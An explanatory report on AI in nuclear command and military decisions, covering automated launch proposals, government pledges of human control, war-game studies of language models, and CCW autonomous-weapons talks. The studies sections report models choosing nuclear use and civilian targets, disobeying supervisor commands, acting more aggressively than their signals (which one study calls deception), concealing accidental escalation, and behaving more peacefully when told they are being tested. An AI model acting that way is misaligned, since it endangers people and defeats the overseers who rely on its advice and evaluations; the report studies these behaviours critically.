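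They would address this by requiring several algorithms of different design to agree before data moved forward, with a person stepping in if they did not. With two fully independent sensors, each with that error rate, the risk would fall to roughly one in eight million. The argument therefore depends on the faults being independent. In 1979, the training data entered through the computers that processed the sensors' reports, so more sensors would not have kept it off the screens.

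A reply in War on the Rocks, the online magazine that had published Lowther and McGiffin's article, called an autonomous system "a recipe for disaster" and accused them of misreading the threat. Speed matters most for missiles in silos, which an enemy might destroy before they launch. The United States also keeps nuclear-armed submarines hidden at sea, which could retaliate hours or days after an attack. Retaliating sooner would not stop warheads already in flight.

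A government worried that the president might die can also authorise other people to act. Schwartz and Horowitz note that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority to others in some circumstances. Delegation risks a launch by a rogue or mistaken officer, but an officer can at least question whether the alarm makes sense.

An automatic system would also be a tempting target for hackers. Schwartz and Horowitz cite war games in which many players who could exploit a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

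*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. That seems plausible, since a country with few missiles and no submarines at sea has more reason to fear losing its whole arsenal in a first strike. It may also have less money for a second, independent set of sensors.

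### Are automated threats more credible?

A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz wanted to know whether handing the launch decision to a computer has a similar effect.

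British participants were asked to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All of them first read a vague warning from Vladimir Putin against using missiles or strike aircraft to help Estonia, then an explicit threat to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In one version of the threat, Putin kept control of the launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected that NATO had crossed the line. Members of the public read one version, while members of Parliament read both in random order.

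| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO crossed the line? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Did it make people less willing to cross the line? | Yes | No clear difference | Yes, by 0.18 points on a 7-point scale |
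| Did it make an accidental launch seem more likely? | Yes, by 13 percentage points | Yes | No clear difference |

People in the first experiment were told that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, wording that probably exaggerated the effect. The later two experiments dropped that phrase. Oddly, automation made members of Parliament slightly more inclined to back down, although it did not make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have felt less sure of their estimates, or found it easier to justify giving way to a machine. The average member still leaned towards crossing the line.

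In all three experiments, participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real threat would rarely have that advantage. It works only if the other side can see that the leader has given up control, but a real leader could bluff or keep a secret way to turn the system off, and the other side would know that.

The findings are still concerning because a leader needs only to believe that automation would help. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend these systems. In their scenario the attacker uses automation to protect a conquest, whereas Lowther and McGiffin have defence in mind. If a sensor mistook a NATO exercise for a strike, automated retaliation would start the war that the threat was meant to prevent.

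### What governments have promised

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly endorsed some form of human control over nuclear use. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea. The seven statements, collected in the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, vary considerably in wording.

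| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States | It will keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (May 2026) |
| Britain | It will maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times (June 2022) |
| France | With Britain and the United States, it will maintain human control of all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (August 2022) |
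| Russia | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons (2026) |
| China | People must take ultimate responsibility, and relevant weapons must be under human control (November 2025) |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons "will remain under human control" (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | It supports the principle of meaningful human control over nuclear use and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it |

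China's clearest statement on the launch decision came in November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." The statement was not a treaty, and it did not mention the warnings or advice that might inform that decision.

The US Congress put a related principle into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. This is narrower than the American statement of May 2026 because it covers carrying out a decision but not the information behind it. But a law is harder for a president to withdraw than the October 2024 framework, whose nuclear prohibition has almost certainly lapsed.

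International documents have not consistently included the British, French and American wording. The final document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea repeated it, and those three states and Pakistan endorsed the document. The original draft of a 2023 American-led declaration on military AI contained similar language, but Kimball notes that the published version does not.

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies ruling out systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution is not legally binding.

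No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. Russia said the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. Their votes suggest that these three governments want to keep using AI in the steps before a launch, but do not show that they want machines to launch missiles.

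On December 4, 2026, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to ensure human control of their weapons and warned about AI in early-warning systems, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference.

### What a human decision leaves open

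A president might be told that an attack is 94 percent likely, that it comes from a particular country and that there are three possible responses. If the president picked one and officers carried it out, every promise to keep the launch decision in human hands would be honoured, even though software had combined the sensor data, calculated the likelihood and drawn up the list of responses.

Yet software may have settled much of the decision by then. The 94 percent might be based on two sources that share a fault, or on an overestimate of the enemy's hostility. If the list of options leaves out "wait for the radar", the president has to think of it with six minutes left. Kimball's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) warns of such lists, and of automation bias in leaders under stress.

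The American, British and French wording goes further than the rest because it covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. But it requires a person to be involved in those actions and does not limit what the software may do. An officer who reads the 94 percent figure and forwards it might satisfy this requirement. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or limits on AI tools in nuclear operations, and no active talks among the major nuclear states about how to apply the principle.

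Kimball proposes "firebreaks" to fill some of the gap. One is to keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch systems. This would prevent an automatic launch, but it would not stop a president from ordering one because of a false assessment. His proposal to bar AI from choosing nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war, more directly addresses the strike options a president is given. Outsiders would struggle to verify either rule, because governments do not let rivals inspect their warning centres.

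He also wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would help regardless of what software they use, because a leader who doesn't have to respond before the warheads land can wait to find out whether the attack is real. Lowther and McGiffin would object that waiting means accepting the first strike and possibly losing the leadership and many of the weapons.

There is a reasonable case for using AI earlier, when there is time to check its work. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay argues that simulations with language models could help leaders explore how crises escalate, while people keep the decisions. Planners could spend months testing the results against history and human war games. They would still need to record which assumptions came from the models, because a plan drawn up this way in peacetime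 could be one of the president's three options years later.

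## Do language models escalate in simulated crises?

Keay's proposal to explore crises with language models works only if planners know whether the models tend towards escalation or restraint. Researchers mainly test this by having models play the leaders of rival states over many turns, or by asking a model to pick one course of action from a list. In almost all of these studies the model decides alone, so the results are only indirect evidence about models that advise people.

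### The first war games

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, each of which played all eight countries in an invented world. The games began with peace, an invasion or a cyber-attack, and over 14 simulated days each country chose from 27 actions, including peace negotiations, disarmament and nuclear attack (Elbaum and Panter, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, 2025). All five models escalated early on in every case, and Rivera's team found no pattern that predicted when. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones and that nuclear attacks were rare.

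The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2, which date from 2022 and 2023. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers, escalated the most. No army is likely to buy such a model, so the result matters mainly as a sign that this kind of training reduces escalation.

Max Lamparth and colleagues, also in 2024, compared models of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generation with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed. Few later studies include human players, so it is hard to tell whether the escalation they find is high.

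In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. In the simulations, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known test. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states that loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are now about a year old, and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 18 months old.

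On every turn, each model wrote an assessment of the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time.

The models chose from 30 actions. Eight were concessions, up to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 11 were diplomatic, economic or conventional, and ten were nuclear. Payne gave each action a score, such as 450 for a single tactical nuclear strike, 850 for a threat against major cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores.

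At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) and the level of strategic threats in 16 (76 percent). In the remaining game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without either side going beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it reached tactical use (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
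| Games in which it reached strategic threats (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Actions that matched its public signal | 72% | 50% | 75% |
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing badly. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting positions, which they did 45 times, or about 7 percent of the time. After nuclear threats or strikes at any level, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

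Claude Sonnet 4 usually did what it had announced while the stakes were low. Once its actions reached the middle of the scale, 70 percent of them went further than its signal. Payne calls this deception, and the models' written reasoning often describes it that way. The record clearly shows the mismatch, but the written reasoning is weaker evidence of a motive. The briefings also gave each leader a personality. They described one as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so Gemini was partly following its briefing when it wrote that its unpredictability was a tool. Payne points out that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in each role, which suggests the briefings explain only some of the behaviour.

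Deadlines affected GPT-5.2 the most. In the nine games without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17 percent of its appearances and lost every game against another model. In the 12 games that ended after a fixed number of turns, it reached that level every time and won three quarters of its games. A safety test without a deadline would have made this model look much more restrained than a test with one.

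However, the deadline games also used different scenarios. One included a warning that an enemy was about to launch a nuclear first strike. In another, defeat would mean the end of the regime, and in a third, whoever held more territory on turn 15 would win everything. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. To do that, he would have to run the same crisis with and without a time limit.

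### Why 95 percent of games is not 95 percent of decisions

Many readers took Payne's result to mean that the models nearly always chose nuclear weapons. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* correctly reported that the figure of 95 percent was a share of games, but a game contained many decisions. The average was 15.7 turns, or about 31 choices for the two players together. If each choice had an independent 10 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, the chance of at least one in a game would be

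1 − 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.96.

If a model chose nuclear weapons 10 percent of the time, about 96 percent of games would therefore include nuclear use. At 5 percent per choice, about 80 percent would. Choices in a crisis are not independent, because one side's strike makes the other's more likely, so the formula shows only how quickly small rates add up.

Payne's own numbers imply that between about 4 and 11 percent of choices were actually at 450 or above. The tournament had 658 choices, two per turn. His appendix counts 28 at 450 or above, but it leaves out the last turn of each game, when such choices were probably common, because there was no later turn in which to observe the response. If both players had gone that high on the last turn of every game, the total would still be only 70. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical forum post, similarly concludes from one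 of Payne's charts that no model went to 450 or above in more than 11 percent of its actions.

The rate per crisis is useful for judging the risk that a crisis leads to even one nuclear explosion, while a planner who wants to know how often one answer will recommend a strike needs the rate per choice.

The 95 percent figure may also include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. Payne counts every action at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, but the actions at 850 and 950 are a threat and a final warning. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) adds to the confusion because its 95 percent is a different figure, the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

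The simulation also included accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even just a signal, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The program disclosed the accident to that model but not to its opponent. Accidents occurred 46 times, in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

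All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less severe action, and a simulated accident escalated it to all-out war. One of those choices was a final warning. The other was several tactical strikes, described in GPT-5.2's output as "strictly limited to military targets", which the program moved up three steps to an attack on the capital and other cities. Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war.

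An accident could also turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike. Payne does not report how many of the 20 games reached the tactical level only by accident, so deliberate use could have occurred in fewer than 95 percent of them. The forum post is right that totals that include accidents exaggerate how aggressively the models chose to act. But accidents can't explain why the models often chose actions one or two steps below the worst, or why they never chose a concession.

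### Did the game reward escalation?

The rules explain part of this. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to how much further it had escalated, and a five-point lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities counted for much less until one side had reached the tactical level, so a limited strike made later threats more valuable. A concession usually lost territory, and the scoring did not reward trades like President Kennedy's secret agreement in 1962 to remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban crisis.

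League and Dawson (2026), analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that the goal given to an AI player may greatly affect whether it escalates. They had AI players act out a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states. The players wrote their own moves and set their own aims, and they defused the crisis. They did so again after the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

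League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and do not claim that their results are conclusive. Their game also differed from Payne's in letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and League and Dawson cannot tell which difference affected the results. To find out, they propose running the game a few hundred times with a single model.

If goals do cause the escalation, that would not be very reassuring. Staff officers usually ask how to achieve an objective set by someone above them, rather than what a country might want to do about a border, and that is closer to the version in which the players used nuclear weapons.

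Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, look to the training data for an explanation instead. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war after the first strike. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and discuss their doubts in closed meetings that are not covered in the training data. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie did not test it. The explanation from goals could also be true, since a model told to win may draw on the training data about winning.

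They argue that games between models show how models behave, not how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a strong objection to using such games to predict a war, but a weaker one to using them to test a model that a headquarters plans to consult, because the purpose of the test is to learn how the model behaves.

### The same questions, asked five times

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models without an opponent, scoring or accidents. For their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026, experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country had to decide and adding sentences about the danger. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of 380,560 answers.

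In each escalation scenario, a model recommended one of five courses: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Recommendations to threaten or use nuclear force ranged from 8 percent of answers for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, and nearly all of these were for threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

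GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 percent of its answers here, but reached Payne's tactical level in 64 percent of its games. Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games instead of individual choices and treats severe threats as use. The rest probably reflects the pressure that builds over many turns as an opponent keeps pushing and a deadline approaches, so a model that looks cautious on a single question can still use nuclear weapons by the fifteenth turn.

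The answers also varied between runs. All five runs produced the same answer on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent, the same model gave a nuclear answer in at least one run and a non-nuclear answer in another.

| Model | All five answers the same | Both nuclear and non-nuclear answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
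| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |

An officer who wanted a nuclear threat on the list of options could often get one by running the prompt again, and the commander reading the list would not know how many attempts it had taken. More consistent models are not necessarily more restrained, however. Gemini was the most consistent model but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

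The models' choices depended heavily on which country they advised. On average, they chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of answers for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias. Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and many of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But a model that chooses nuclear options three times as often for North Korea as for the United States could still mislead an analyst who uses it to predict North Korea's next move.

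These patterns do not carry over well from one test to another. In an earlier benchmark by the same lead author, which covered foreign policy more broadly, models were most aggressive when advising the United States or Britain, as Elbaum and Panter report. The two results don't contradict each other, because the earlier benchmark used older models and asked about military force in general. But they show that one set of questions isn't enough to establish whether a model is hawkish or dovish towards a country.

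Adding sentences to the prompt had a smaller effect. Telling the models that the state's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as an option raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The other five models showed no clear change. Mentioning a tactical strike instead made a clear difference only for DeepSeek.

Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 percent of the crisis scenarios, but both Gemini and GLM refused to cooperate with arms control agreements in about 70 percent of answers. Almost every answer from every model opposed a country building its own nuclear weapons.

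### How far can users change the behaviour?

Elbaum and Panter think users can control much of the escalation. They repeated the peaceful version of Rivera's war game with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024 with little safety training. They changed the temperature, which determines how random a model's wording is, and added fewer than 50 words to the prompt.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
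|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh objectives against the risk of a reaction | 28% |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation first | 57% |

With the last instruction, none of the ten runs included a nuclear attack. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They chose a small, lightly trained model because they expected it to be harder to restrain than the products governments buy. That is reasonable, but a stronger model might respond less to one sentence in a long briefing, and they tested no other models.

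A lower score also doesn't necessarily mean better advice. The researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well. Jensen and colleagues ran their benchmark at a temperature of 1. A lower setting would probably have produced more agreement between runs, but that agreement would have made a model look more certain without giving it any better information.

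*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt emphasised coercion, and escalation fell sharply when it emphasised norms. The study counted economic pressure and harsh statements as escalation, so it is not evidence about war. It does suggest that the wording of a prompt still has a large effect on how models from the spring of 2026 behave, and that a careless user can increase escalation.

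The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models read about nine rounds of a worsening conflict and chose the next move for the only side with nuclear weapons. A launch would win the game without risk of retaliation. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Members of an alliance who query the same model in different languages could therefore receive different advice.

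### Strikes on hospitals and refugee camps

Military advice can also go wrong without escalation, for example by recommending unlawful targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted Rivera's design to test whether models would choose such targets. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 each played 30 air conflicts among six unnamed countries. The 30 available actions included strikes on five kinds of civilian target, such as hospitals, refugee camps and religious gatherings.

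All three models chose civilian targets, Llama in two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in a sixth. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target, such as a power plant, rose from an average of 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall based these estimates on a few historical attacks for each kind of target and offers them only for comparing models.

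Here too, the share of simulations with a civilian strike looks much worse than the share of actions that were civilian strikes. Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns can take at most 252 actions. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, about 1.4 percent of that maximum, and Gemini averaged 0.9, about 0.4 percent. Those rates are still alarming for deliberate attacks on places such as hospitals, which the law of war protects.

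Half of the actions on the menu were strikes, which Drinkall accepts may have encouraged aggression. No proper planning staff would list a refugee camp as an option, and the models' targets did not need approval from a lawyer or a validation board. The experiment therefore shows that these models, now between one and a half and two and a half years old, would not reliably reject an unlawful option, but not how often they would propose one unprompted.

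### What happens when the prompt mentions a test

All of these studies assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) checked that assumption with 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model played a leader and rated from 0 to 100 how willing it was to start a war. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Half of them began with an extra sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values."

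That sentence lowered the average score from 20.7 to 7.3, and scores fell for all 20 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on scores in 17 of the models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect in 12. This was mostly because success and public support counted for less, as the weight of civilian deaths did not clearly increase overall.

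The sentence mentions human values as well as a test, so it also works as an instruction about what to consider. The models may have been following that instruction rather than hiding anything, and a person who read the sentence might answer differently too. Chupilkin says that the result does not establish deception and that the experiment cannot separate the effects of the individual words. A version that said only "This is a test" would help isolate the effect of mentioning a test.

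A buyer who announces a safety test in the prompt may see more peaceful behaviour than officers will get from the same model. Other framings could make a model look more aggressive in testing than it would be in use. When Touchent asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, several models refused to answer, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A model may choose to launch more readily in a game than in a real crisis, or it may respond the same way in both.

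### From the game to the staff officer

Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", and that he is concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions. If such a model includes a nuclear threat in a list of three options in a fifth of cases, leaders will consider such threats more often than they otherwise would. Jensen and colleagues worry that this could make nuclear threats seem normal. Their benchmark is useful here because choosing between prepared courses of action is close to what staffs do.

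The test is less realistic in offering only a short list of answers. A real adviser could ask for more intelligence, suggest a private message to the other side or recommend consulting allies. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation questions, models picked it 19 percent of the time. But across all subjects, at least one of two expert reviewers matched 70 percent of the alternatives the models proposed to the answer they had usually given before. The short list therefore probably did not distort the results badly.

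These simulations leave out the officers a model would advise. Officers might accept a reckless suggestion or reject it, and experiments on automation bias and algorithm aversion give reasons to expect both. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), from George Mason University, put 15 NATO attachés and senior officers in a war game with ChatGPT, but they played against the model instead of taking its advice. To measure how a model's advice affects decisions, researchers could put officers with and without a model through the same simulated crisis, much as they could with a targeting tool.

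Developers have also released stronger models than any in these studies. The newest models tested so far, in Chupilkin's panel from the summer of 2026, were asked the simplest questions and only had to give a number. The long nuclear games with published results for each model used GPT-5.2 and its contemporaries. Military versions come with their own instructions, documents and tools, any of which could change the answers. An armed force that wants to know how its own model behaves in a crisis would have to test that exact system, and test it again after each update.

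## Which uses has the international debate covered, and which has it left out?

Diplomats have spent more than a decade debating weapons that choose and attack targets without a further human order. Their main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Consulting a language model in a crisis is a different part of the chain of decision, and no treaty requires an armed force to test the model before its staff do so.

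### Why the talks are about weapons

The CCW works through protocols, each with rules for one category of weapon or hazard. It has five so far, and one on autonomous weapons would be the sixth, as Magnus Løvold explains in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, which advocates for international law. His reports on the talks are unusually detailed but clearly favour a treaty.

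The protocol on blinding lasers shows why this structure suits weapons better than software. It bans lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not rangefinders that might injure an eye by accident. Negotiators could make that distinction because a laser's power and optics reveal a good deal about its purpose. A program that ranks buildings may have the same design whether an officer uses it to find a barracks or to avoid a hospital.

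The parties also decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. This gives anyone who wants an agreement a reason to keep the subject narrow. A definition that covered intelligence work would give more governments an interest in objecting, including some that support rules on weapons.

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons dates from 2016. It has mostly avoided making AI part of the definition of these weapons, according to Blanchard and Bruun, who note that some people class even landmines as autonomous weapons. The talks are therefore about what a weapon does without a person, whatever technology it uses.

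### What the expert group drafted

In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature." That wording let governments draft together without agreeing whether they were writing a treaty or guidelines. The Dutch chair then produced a series of drafts known as the rolling text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

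The definition changed several times. The July 2024 version, reproduced in Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), covered a weapon system that "after activation, can select and engage a target". By September 2025 delegates were arguing about whether the weapon must also "identify" the target, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes as one of that week's most debated issues. According to the same group's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, the chair put the word back in December and added a sentence meant to stop it from narrowing the definition.

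The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It adds that a weapon still counts if an operator has set the parameters of the target.

The drone that searches the river road for rocket launchers would fall under this definition, even though an operator told it what to look for. A drone that follows a truck its pilot has marked would not, because the pilot selected the truck. Targeting software in a distant headquarters would probably count if it sent coordinates straight to a launcher that fired at those coordinates, since the two would work as one system. If an officer had to approve each target, the system would probably fall outside the definition, however little time the officer had. The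 draft does not explain which operator actions count as intervention.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) warns that the word "identify" could still narrow the scope of the rules. Suppose software at headquarters finds 12 launchers and a drone chooses which one to hit. A government could argue that the rules do not apply to the drone because it only selects and engages a target that the software had already identified.

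The draft has two tiers. The upper tier prohibits some weapons and uses outright, including weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise cannot be used lawfully. It also forbids using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Human Rights Watch objects that these paragraphs largely repeat existing law. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that both the group and Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

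The lower tier regulates everything else through "context-appropriate human judgement and control". States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. According to one line, states should restrict these weapons to "military objects". Read literally, that would rule out targeting soldiers, but it is only a "should", which helps explain why campaigners want an explicit ban.

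The draft's only provision on automation bias is that states should take measures "to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". It names no test, training standard or minimum review time. In an autonomous attack nobody approves the individual target, so the bias can affect only the people who launch or supervise the weapon. Automation bias is a larger problem for officers who review lists of nominated targets, but the draft does not cover the software they use.

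### The cuts of September 2026

The expert group held its last session under the 2023 mandate from August 31 to September 4, 2026. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that ethics be taken into account. Human Rights Watch added that the final report dropped references to designing and developing the weapons and to explaining and tracing their decisions. The legal framework also narrowed from international law in general to the law of war, which leaves out human rights law.

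The two delegations also deleted a provision that people must review military targets identified by AI before an attack. This was probably the closest the talks came to a rule on target nomination. The provision would have ruled out most autonomous attacks if it required a person to review each target, but if approving a type of target in advance was enough, the United States could have accepted it under its own directive.

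The final report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and still restricts weapons that cannot operate within the law. IANS does not list the automation bias clause among the deletions. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the adopted text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The organisation wanted negotiations to start, so it had a reason to judge the text generously, but it had also just criticised the cuts in detail.

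### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties had to decide what to do next at a review conference in Geneva that opened on November 16. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a binding protocol, with 25 days of talks in 2027 and a complete draft that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days of talks a year in 2027 and 2028, as Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

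News reports gave very different figures for the support behind a treaty, because they were counting different things.

| Number of states | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 163 | Votes on October 29, 2026, in the General Assembly's First Committee, for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding |
| 130 | States that have expressed general support for a binding instrument since campaigners began keeping track |
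| 98 | States that campaigners counted at the conference as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one |
| 76 | States willing, by early September, to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text; 70 of them are parties to the CCW |

Stop Killer Robots' headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, counts all 98 as supporters. The legal news service Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the number of firm supporters was probably lower. The 76 states had endorsed versions of the text from before the September cuts.

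By the campaign's count only about a dozen states oppose a binding instrument. Under consensus, one would have been enough.

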